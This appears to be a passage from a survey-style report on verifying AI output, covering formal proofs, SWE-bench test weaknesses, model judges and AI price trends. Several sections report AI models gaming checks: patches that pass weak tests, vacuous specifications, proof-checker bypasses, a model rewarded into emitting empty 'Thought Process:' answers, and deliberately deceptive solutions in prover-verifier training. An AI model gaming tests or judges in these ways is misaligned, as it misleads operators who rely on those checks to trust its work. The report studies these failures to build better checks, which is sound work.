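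### Fewer errors, more predictable errors, and cost

| Change | Effect on errors | Effect on predictability | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining when two answers disagree | Fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones | A refusal shows where help is needed | Two extra calls per question |
| Retrieving sources | Fewer factual errors when the search succeeds | Readers can check the source | Search and more input tokens |
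| Forcing a valid format | Removes format errors only | Other software can always read the output | Very little |
| Adding a note-taking tool | No reduction on long tasks | Not shown | More steps and input tokens |
| Stating the penalty for errors | More refusals when errors are costly | The operator can adjust how often the model declines | One or two sentences per prompt |
| Voting on very small steps | No errors in a million steps of one puzzle | Slow votes reveal difficult steps | At least three calls per step |

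Predictability matters more when nobody reviews an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be useful to someone who checks its output, but may be unacceptable when nobody does. In an unsupervised system, an agent that completes 85 percent of tasks and passes the rest to a person may be better than one that completes 90 percent and gets the rest wrong without warning.

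## Evidence on exact checks: program tests and formal proofs

When an operator can check a model's output with a mechanical rule, they don't have to rely on the model's confidence or on agreement between its answers. Program tests and formal proofs both provide such checks, but they guarantee different things.

### What a test and a proof guarantee

Suppose a model writes a function that should return the largest number in a list. A test runs the function on the list [5, 3, 7] and checks that it returns 7. Passing shows only that the function works on that list, since a function that returns the last number would also pass. Adding the list [7, 3, 5] would catch this mistake, but no set of tests can cover every possible list.

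A formal specification states the requirement for all inputs, in a language that a computer can process. Here it could be:

for every non-empty list, the result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger

Suppose the function stores the first number and replaces it whenever it reads a larger one. A proof can show that, after each step, the stored number comes from the part of the list already read and no number in that part is larger. This is true after the first number and stays true after each new one, whether or not the function replaces the stored number. At the end, the function has read the whole list, so it meets the specification. A proof checker verifies these steps mechanically, and the result covers lists that nobody thought to test.

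The guarantee covers only what the specification states. The table shows the results of checking three faulty functions against the single test, a specification that leaves out half the requirement, and the full specification.

| What the function returns | Test: [5, 3, 7] gives 7 | Proof that no number is larger | Proof of the full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last number | Passes | Fails | Fails |
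| The largest number plus one | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The largest number, when the user wanted the one furthest from zero | Passes | Passes | Passes |

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an even weaker specification for the same function, which allows any result of zero or more. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, therefore accepts a version that always returns 0, although a single test would expose the error. A few tests are worth running even on code that has a proof.

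A proof checker such as Lean shows that a stated theorem follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small core program, makes the final check, and other programs can check exported proofs independently (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). Independent checks are useful because checkers can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes one, since fixed, that made Lean show a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Apart from such bugs, wrong proofs never pass, so the ceiling on retries calculated earlier doesn't apply.

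### How many accepted programs are wrong

Program tests sometimes accept incorrect code, and researchers have measured these false acceptances on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each project's developers wrote the tests with their own fix in mind, so a different, incorrect change to the code can pass.

*UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write additional tests. On SWE-bench Lite, these rejected 170 of the 599 patches (28.4 percent) that had passed the original tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from a larger pool, they rejected 92 of 584 such patches (15.7 percent).

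*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened weak tests in two stages. It first added tests for code that a patch affected but the original tests never ran. It then generated plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote new tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20 percent. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the patches came from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, and that all 30 changed rank.

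These figures allow a rough estimate of the false-acceptance rate. If each of the 30 systems attempted all 500 tasks, the original tests rejected 3,959 patches. If those patches and the 2,184 rejected later were all wrong, the original tests accepted about 36 percent of the wrong patches. That is much higher than the 10 percent in the earlier example of retries with an imperfect check.

Other studies found fewer errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one in which 12.75 percent of an agent's patches were wrong but passed, and another in which an average of 7.8 percent of passing patches from three systems were wrong. The studies examined different patches and used different methods to find faults, so no single percentage applies to program tests in general. Some errors can easily be caught by running more tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found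 that running only the test files changed in the original fix inflated the benchmark's scores. It recommends running all the developers' tests by default, although some wrong patches passed even then.

Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. Before their main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the original fix. They revised or removed those tests. Existing benchmarks have the same fault. A corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests required details, such as a particular wording or order, that the task description did not specify. An operator who adds tests should try them on several correct solutions as well as on wrong ones.

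### Can models write code with proofs?

A model that writes a proof along with its code can avoid the gaps that tests leave. Three languages are common in this research. Dafny and Verus, which works with the programming language Rust, use an automatic solver to fill in most of the proof, so the model often needs to supply only hints. In Lean, the model usually has to write more of the proof itself.

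In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers also screened the answers for known ways of bypassing the checker, such as leaving a placeholder in place of a proof.

| What the model had to write | Language | Date | Success rate |
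|---|---|---|---|
| Code and proof | Dafny | September 2025 | 82% |
| Code and proof | Verus | September 2025 | 44% |
| Code and proof | Lean | September 2025 | 27% |
| Missing proof hints only | Dafny | September 2025 | 89% |
| Specification, code and proof | Rust | May 2026 | 5.5% |
| Specification, code and proof | Rust, by way of Dafny | November 2026 | 7.8% |

The first three rows don't isolate the effect of the language, because more than half of the Lean tasks come from a collection with no Dafny or Verus versions. The models in those rows are also more than a year old.

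The fourth row shows how much newer models can help on DafnyBench, a benchmark in which models restore missing hints in existing programs. The best success rate was originally about 68 percent, and a later model reached 89 percent on the same kind of task, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Bursuc and colleagues report 96 percent, but that figure counts a task as solved if any one of several models solved it.

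Success rates are much lower when the model also has to write the specification. The last two rows are for *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive programming problems. With one attempt each, GPT-5.5 completed 5.5 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 1.9 percent. Vempaty and colleagues put Opus 4.7 in a harness with separate agents for planning, specification, coding and proof, and 7.8 percent of its attempts succeeded. The harness may have helped as much as switching to a better model would have, but it also gave Opus more chances to repair its work, so the results aren't directly comparable.

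### Programs that pass because they promise little

A high rate of accepted proofs can mean that the specifications require very little. Vempaty and colleagues used Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing Python programs through Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs on HumanEval, but only 5.3 percent of those stated any condition that the result had to meet. For the rest, Dafny checked basic properties, such as that the program would finish, but did not prove that the answer was right.

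Only 1.9 percent had a condition that referred to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues emphasise this lower figure, but they acknowledge that a condition written into the code can be just as meaningful, so 5.3 percent is the fairer measure of how many programs had any condition on their results.

Their own harness requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5 percent of the programs with accepted proofs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 14.8 percent failed on VeriContest. If the tests were right, the specifications for most of these failed programs presumably didn't capture what the problem required. These failure rates are similar to the error rates found with ordinary tests, although the benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. Proofs are more dependable when a person who understands the task has checked the specification.

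### The OpenAI papers of October 2026

Proof checking is especially useful in mathematics because people have often agreed on the statement before a model tries to prove it. In 2026, AI systems began to use proof checking on a very large scale.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that paper (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). This is weak evidence for the value of Lean, since one error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the papers had no Lean code. The better reason to trust the checked theorems is that Lean would have rejected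 a proof with such an error.

A reader still has to find out which theorem Lean checked. According to Xena, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, 290 OpenAI theorems have Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result.

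The same care applies to OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted a proof that there is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, and one such space is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that this goes beyond the theorem Lean checked.

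Small slips can also change what a formal statement means. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two others, and that the same is true for all higher powers. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this statement as valid code but reject any attempted proof of it. A slip that made the theorem weaker than intended would be more dangerous, because the weaker theorem could have a valid proof.

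### What it cost to check Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, so the mathematics was not new. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the work took 13 million lines of Lean and about 6 billion output tokens, and that the research model was roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million tokens, the output would cost about $240,000, excluding input tokens and earlier failed attempts.

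Checking the finished proof was far cheaper. A complete build took 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. That is 563 core-hours, or about $28 at an assumed 5 cents per core-hour. The build also needed 512 gigabytes of memory. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, first tried to check the code on his own computer, which ran out of memory.

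People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and gave occasional advice on priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually checked each other's before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early. The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and had no gaps. One outside tool confirmed that the code proved the intended statement, and a second, independently written checker accepted the whole proof.

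Readers don't have to trust the agents' intermediate definitions, because the final theorem uses only terms that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already defines. They can check one line themselves and let the computer check the other 13 million. However, when the team updated Lean and Mathlib, 19 percent of the proof files needed individual repairs. The proof also contains many duplicated statements and special cases of famous theorems, so other mathematicians can't easily build on it.

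Smaller projects need much less. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, a result about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can check their own papers with a subscription to a frontier model.

### When the statement takes thousands of lines

The company Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the original proof filled about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues),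 lists 31 contributors, so the work was far from fully automatic.

The formalization work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, as well as many small slips. The most serious, which human readers had missed or left uncorrected, was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem was true. Axiom proved the theorem another way.

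The statement Axiom proved is much harder to check than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of exceptional groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet contain. In November, Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully, and considered the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement was right. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any proof. But if a definition let in too much, the theorem might be weaker than intended but still provable.

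AI has therefore made writing formal proofs much faster, but people still have to read the statements and definitions and decide how to organise the results so that others can reuse them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that rushing it could do lasting damage. Axiom designed its next project for reuse. It reports in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* that it formalized the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry, as a single library that other proofs can import.

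### How much everyday work has an exact specification?

Some ordinary software suits formal proof very well. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, into Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. Compression has an unusually simple main requirement, that decompressing the data must return the original.

Proofs of narrow properties are already routine in some settings. Amazon's cloud storage service uses automatic solvers about a billion times a day in its security controls, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Such a check might show that no outsider can read a private file, but not that the rest of the system works.

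There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much everyday work people could specify this way. Bursuc and colleagues note that formal verification covers only a tiny fraction of software because it has taken much more labour than programming. If proofs take less labour, that fraction should rise, but someone will still have to turn the customer's wishes into exact conditions.

Many office tasks have parts that a program can check exactly, such as whether an invoice adds up, whether a refund is no larger than the payment, or whether every quotation in a report appears in its source. Such checks can't show whether the customer deserved the refund or whether the quotations fairly represent the source. Since exact checks cost almost nothing, an operator can run them first and leave the rest to human reviewers or model judges.

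## Evidence on approximate checks: trained verifiers, model judges and human readers

No program can decide whether a customer deserved a refund or whether an argument in ordinary prose is sound, so a trained model or a person has to judge. As calculated earlier, false acceptances by these judges limit how much retries can help, and false rejections waste attempts.

### Three ways to train a verifier

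The simplest trained verifier scores whole solutions. Developers collect a model's solutions to problems with known answers, label each one by whether its final answer is right, and train a second model to predict the label. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used this method and introduced the GSM8K benchmark. With a verifier choosing among 100 of its solutions, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

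A solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, so a verifier can score each step rather than only the final answer. To train such a verifier for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They scored each solution by multiplying the verifier's estimates of the probability that each step was right. Ten steps at 98 percent each give a score of 82 percent, but lowering one of them to 30 percent reduces the score to 25 percent. Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each competition problem, the step verifier picked a right one 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a final-answer verifier and 69.6 percent for majority voting.

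Step labels take a lot of human work and still contain errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an estimate that about 20 percent of these labels are wrong. Step verifiers can also reward style. In one study from the survey, training a model against a step verifier raised the model's scores, but 43 percent of the gain disappeared when the researchers reworded its answers.

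The third kind of verifier writes a critique before giving a score. This takes more computation, but a person or another model can then check whether the faults it names are real.

### Training a prover with a proof verifier

DeepSeek used a critique-writing verifier to train a model that proves theorems in ordinary mathematical prose. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, experts first gave sample proofs 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for a fatal one. Training then rewarded the verifier with

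1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this formula, a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if it invented the error it describes. The team therefore trained a second model to rate whether the named errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by that rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

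The prover had to write a proof and then a critique of it. The proof's score made up 76 percent of the prover's reward, and the accuracy of the critique made up 24 percent. Without such training, the prover tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

As the prover improved, the verifier missed more errors when it read a proof only once. So the team had it read each new proof many times and kept only the faults that most second-level checks confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, labels made this way entirely replaced human labels.

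The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. Experts graded the proofs. The search took a lot of compute. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques, followed by up to 16 rounds of revision. The proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 critiques, but Shao and colleagues don't report how often a wrong proof would do so.

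Later systems have a similar structure. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent based on Google's Gemini that works on research-level mathematics and has separate parts for writing, checking and revising.

### Checking one suspected error at a time

A verifier can also split its work into looking for possible errors and checking each one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, OSVerify. One component reads the whole solution, then its halves, then smaller pieces, and lists anything that might be wrong. Another judges separately whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or fatal. The system rejects the solution if it confirms a single fatal error.

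The researchers compared this with repeated votes on the whole solution, using the same open model, gpt-oss-120b. They set each method's threshold so that it rejected at most 5 percent of correct solutions.

| Method | Wrong solutions accepted, Putnam problems | Wrong solutions accepted, research-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole solution | 61.6% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 42.0% |
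| OSVerify with extra training for the second component | 10.4% | 37.7% |

These rates determine how much an expert has to read. In the notation used earlier, the number of solutions read for each right one found is

1 + (1 − p) × f ÷ (p × t)

If 5 percent of solutions are right, an expert without a filter reads 20 solutions for each right one. At the research-level rates, the expert reads 13.8 with voting and 8.5 with the trained OSVerify. Each filter rejects up to one in 20 right solutions.

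Nie and colleagues set the thresholds using problems with known solutions, so on new problems the filter could reject more than 5 percent of correct work. They also tried OSVerify on current research, where it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed and helped another system prove three conjectures in the Langlands program, a large area of modern mathematics. Experts confirmed the proofs.

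### Combining weak verifiers

Several weak verifiers may do better together than any of them alone. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 open models in a system called Weaver. Some were trained scorers, and others were general models that gave a yes or no. A plain average works badly because some verifiers are much more accurate than others. Measuring their accuracy normally takes many labelled answers, but Weaver estimates it mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

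Suppose that half the answers are right, that each verifier errs equally often in both directions, and that their errors are independent. Two verifiers with accuracies a and b then agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If verifiers A and B agree on 74 percent of answers, A and C on 58 percent, and B and C on 56 percent, their accuracies must be 90, 80 and 60 percent, assuming most of them do better than chance. When A accepts an answer, the odds that it is right are then multiplied by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), compared with only 1.5 when C accepts it. Weaver also allows for unequal error rates and other shares of right answers, but it needs labels on about 1 percent of the questions to do so.

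The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question in four mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks 100 times.

| How the system chose an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading trained scorers | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A right answer whenever there was one | 91.9% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model of the time, scored 86.7 percent with one answer per problem. Weaver did worse on harder competition problems, where very few of the 100 answers were right.

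Weaver also used a very large amount of computation, 35.35 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) per question. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate its scores reduced this to 1.01 exaFLOPs and kept about 98 percent of the accuracy. That is a 97 percent reduction. The published figure of 99.97 percent probably counts only the computation used for checking. If so, the full set of verifiers used about 34 times as much computation as writing the answers. The small model was trained on questions from the same benchmark, so an operator would probably have to train one for each kind of work.

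### Judges that share their mistakes

Weaver's calculation assumes independent errors, but strong judges tend to make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, for 400 pairs with trusted labels. The judges averaged 92 percent accuracy. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been right 98 percent of the time, but it was right 93.3 percent of the time. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

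number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation of errors)

The three judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, their vote was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the average single judge.

Adding different judges to a panel doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its vote was right on only 91.5 percent of the 400 pairs, because the small models were less accurate. A unanimous panel can also be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole test.

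An operator can still use a panel of judges to trade wrongly accepted answers against wrongly rejected ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that accepted proofs were more likely to be correct when all the judges had to agree, but that a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs. The best cheap open judges agreed with the reference grades as well as frontier models did, at 1 to 10 percent of the cost.

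*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small judges were up to about 10 percent less accurate than frontier models, and up to about 25 percent less consistent when they judged the same proof again. With more specific instructions, some of them matched the frontier models.

### Agreement with people, and known biases

Operators often use a general model as a judge without training it for the job. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made this practice popular. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 percent of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81 percent.

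The same study measured three biases. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65 percent of the time. When they padded an answer with reworded repeats of its own points, GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9 percent of cases, while two weaker judges did so in 91 percent. GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers, giving them a win rate about 10 percent higher than human judges did, though the data were too limited to establish this. Current models may behave differently from these older ones. An operator can cheaply guard against these biases by asking for a verdict in both orders, treating a reversal as a tie, and not having a model judge its own work.

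Judges can also accept answers with no content. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers replaced answers with a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 81 percent of these on average and GPT-4o accepted 15 percent. When another model was trained with rewards from a judge like this, 94 percent of its outputs became "Thought Process:". A judge that works well on ordinary answers can fail once a model is rewarded for passing it.

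Verifiers differ in how often they accept wrong answers and reject right ones. On competition mathematics problems, one model judge in the survey accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. In another test, a trained mathematics scorer accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. When checking medical answers against lists of criteria, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3 percent and wrongly rejected 6.8 percent.

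Many studies measure a judge against another model instead of people. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 52 models as graders of health answers and found agreement of 51 to 95.5 percent with labels from Claude Opus 4.6. Any mistakes that Opus shared with a grader would count as agreement.

Exact checks can also depend on model judges, because a person or a model has to confirm that a formal statement means the same as the original. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) accepted a translation into Lean only if both judge models rated it nearly perfect. In one random sample, this rule matched a human reviewer's decision on 54 of 59 translations.

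### Help for human checkers

Citations let a reader check an answer against its sources, but the presence of a citation doesn't mean that the source supports the answer. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four AI search engines and found that about 75 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and that only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. Search tools have changed a great deal since, so these figures don't show how current ones perform.

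Critiques point readers to possible faults. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained to criticise code found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

False alarms matter because they take up the reader's time and can make good work look bad. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that helps people check their own proofs by translating each step into Lean. The tool rarely passed a faulty proof in user studies, but it marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as wrong and another four as incomplete.

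Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a large model on school mathematics against a much smaller verifier. The large model earned its reward in some rounds for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and in others for convincing it with incorrect ones. The verifier then learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. As training progressed, people with limited time judged the large model's honest solutions more accurately but were worse at spotting errors in its deceptive ones.

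After this training, the large model was less accurate than one trained only to get right answers. But the solutions from the model trained only for right answers were harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as judging solutions from less heavily trained models. Where a person has to approve each answer, some loss of accuracy may be worth accepting.

### Is checking easier than producing?

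For some problems, checking an answer is plainly easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trial division means trying 23 primes before reaching 89, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. People who hope to verify model outputs with little effort often assume that ordinary reasoning is also easier to check than to produce.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges. On a group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter version. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, so a good judge made up for most of the smaller model's disadvantage.

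But the judges often checked an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the two, which fails when they can't solve it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges rejected 49 percent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. In 39 percent of a sample of false rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. On hard mathematics problems, judges that were better at solving were hardly more accurate at judging, and accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

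Stronger models also make errors that are harder to detect. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 percent of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but 83 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones reasoned consistently from an early mistake. An operator who upgrades the model that produces the answers may therefore need a better judge as well.

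Newer models have the same difficulty with advanced proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 proofs written by models and asked other models to judge the same proofs. The table also shows how well each judge could prove undergraduate theorems itself.

| Judge | Theorems it could prove | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 26.7% | 21.1% |
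| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 62.1% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 61.3% | 4.8% |

Opus 4.8 proved almost three times as many theorems as gpt-oss-120b, but as a judge it accepted about as many wrong proofs. The judges that accepted the most wrong proofs also rejected the fewest right ones, so some of the differences between judges reflect how lenient they were. If 30 percent of a model's proofs were right, 56 percent of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be right, compared with 40 percent for Opus 4.8.

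Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so error rates on ordinary proofs should be lower. But models didn't always reach a correct verdict for the correct reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 percent of the wrong proofs but correctly explained the error in only 55.1 percent.

A verifier can do better if it can decline to approve doubtful work. *Theoria* (2026) tested a system that certifies an answer only if it can justify every step. The system certified 105 of 185 answers to very hard exam questions, and 96 of those 105 were right. By the reported figures, it certified about 21 percent of the wrong answers and declined to certify about 32 percent of the right ones.

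Whether checking is easier therefore depends on what the checker is asked. Judging a whole proof requires looking for errors everywhere, and a checker that finds none can't be sure that none exist. It is a much smaller task to decide whether one named step is wrong. On research-level problems, Nie and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b ranked a sound solution above a faulty one 68 percent of the time when it judged whole solutions, but told fatal errors from harmless or imaginary ones 90 percent of the time when it judged single suspected errors.

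Even when the work is split this way, possible errors still have to be found. The same problem arises when a model writes tests for its own program, as in the experiments by Galanti and colleagues, because choosing an input that exposes a fault can take as much understanding as writing the program. Operators can make this easier by asking the model to include its evidence, such as the passage that supports a claim or the figures behind a total, so that the checker has something specific to confirm.

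## Price records: how fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

Price records show how fast AI as a whole gets cheaper for buyers, which experiments on single methods do not. Recent estimates of the price decline range from 7 percent to a factor of 13 a year, largely because researchers hold different things fixed.

### Three ways to measure a fall in price

The simplest measure, which economists call a matched-model index, averages the monthly changes in individual models' list prices. A new model enters the index only in its second month, when it has an earlier price for comparison.

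A hedonic index estimates how the price changes at constant quality. The researcher fits an equation to the prices of all the models on sale:

log price = constant + b × capability + month effect

Here b measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effect measures how the price of a given capability changes over time. If new models are better than old ones but cost the same, the month effect falls.

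Researchers can also pick a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. This method suits a buyer with one well-defined task, but it ignores every other model.

In the following example, models A and B are on sale in January, and C arrives by December.

| Model | Score | Price in January | Price in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 70 | $4 | $4 |
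| C | 70 | not on sale | $1 |

The matched-model index doesn't change, because A and B cost the same as before. The lowest price for a score of 70 falls 75 percent, from $4 to $1, while the lowest price for a score of 50 stays at $1.

The hedonic index falls by 33 percent. The average price (a geometric mean, because the equation uses logs) falls from $2.00 to $1.59, while the average score rises from 60 to 63.3. In the fitted equation, 20 extra points multiply the price by 2.7, so 3.3 extra points raise it by 18 percent. Without any fall in quality-adjusted prices, the higher average score would therefore have cost $2.00 × 1.18 = $2.36, and $1.59 is 33 percent less than that.

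These results all describe the same market. A customer who keeps using B saves nothing, and one who switches to C saves three quarters.

### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year, according to Epoch AI's report *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It is based on the cost of answering the questions, which depends on both the number of tokens a model needs and their price.

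*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. An o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75 percent at an average of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold fall. This is an extreme case, since a 13-fold fall per year would have cut the cost about 47-fold in 18 months.

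The yearly fall in price ranged from 7–10-fold for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. Prices also fell unevenly at times. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by a factor of 75 a year at first but only 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first companies to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it, until competition and better technology bring the price down. An operator whose work models have been able to do for two years can therefore expect smaller savings than at the headline rate. If prices fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, a $100 monthly bill would drop to about $21 after a year, compared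 with $8 at a factor of 13, and only if the operator kept switching to the cheapest adequate model.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

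### Separating technical progress from hardware and competition

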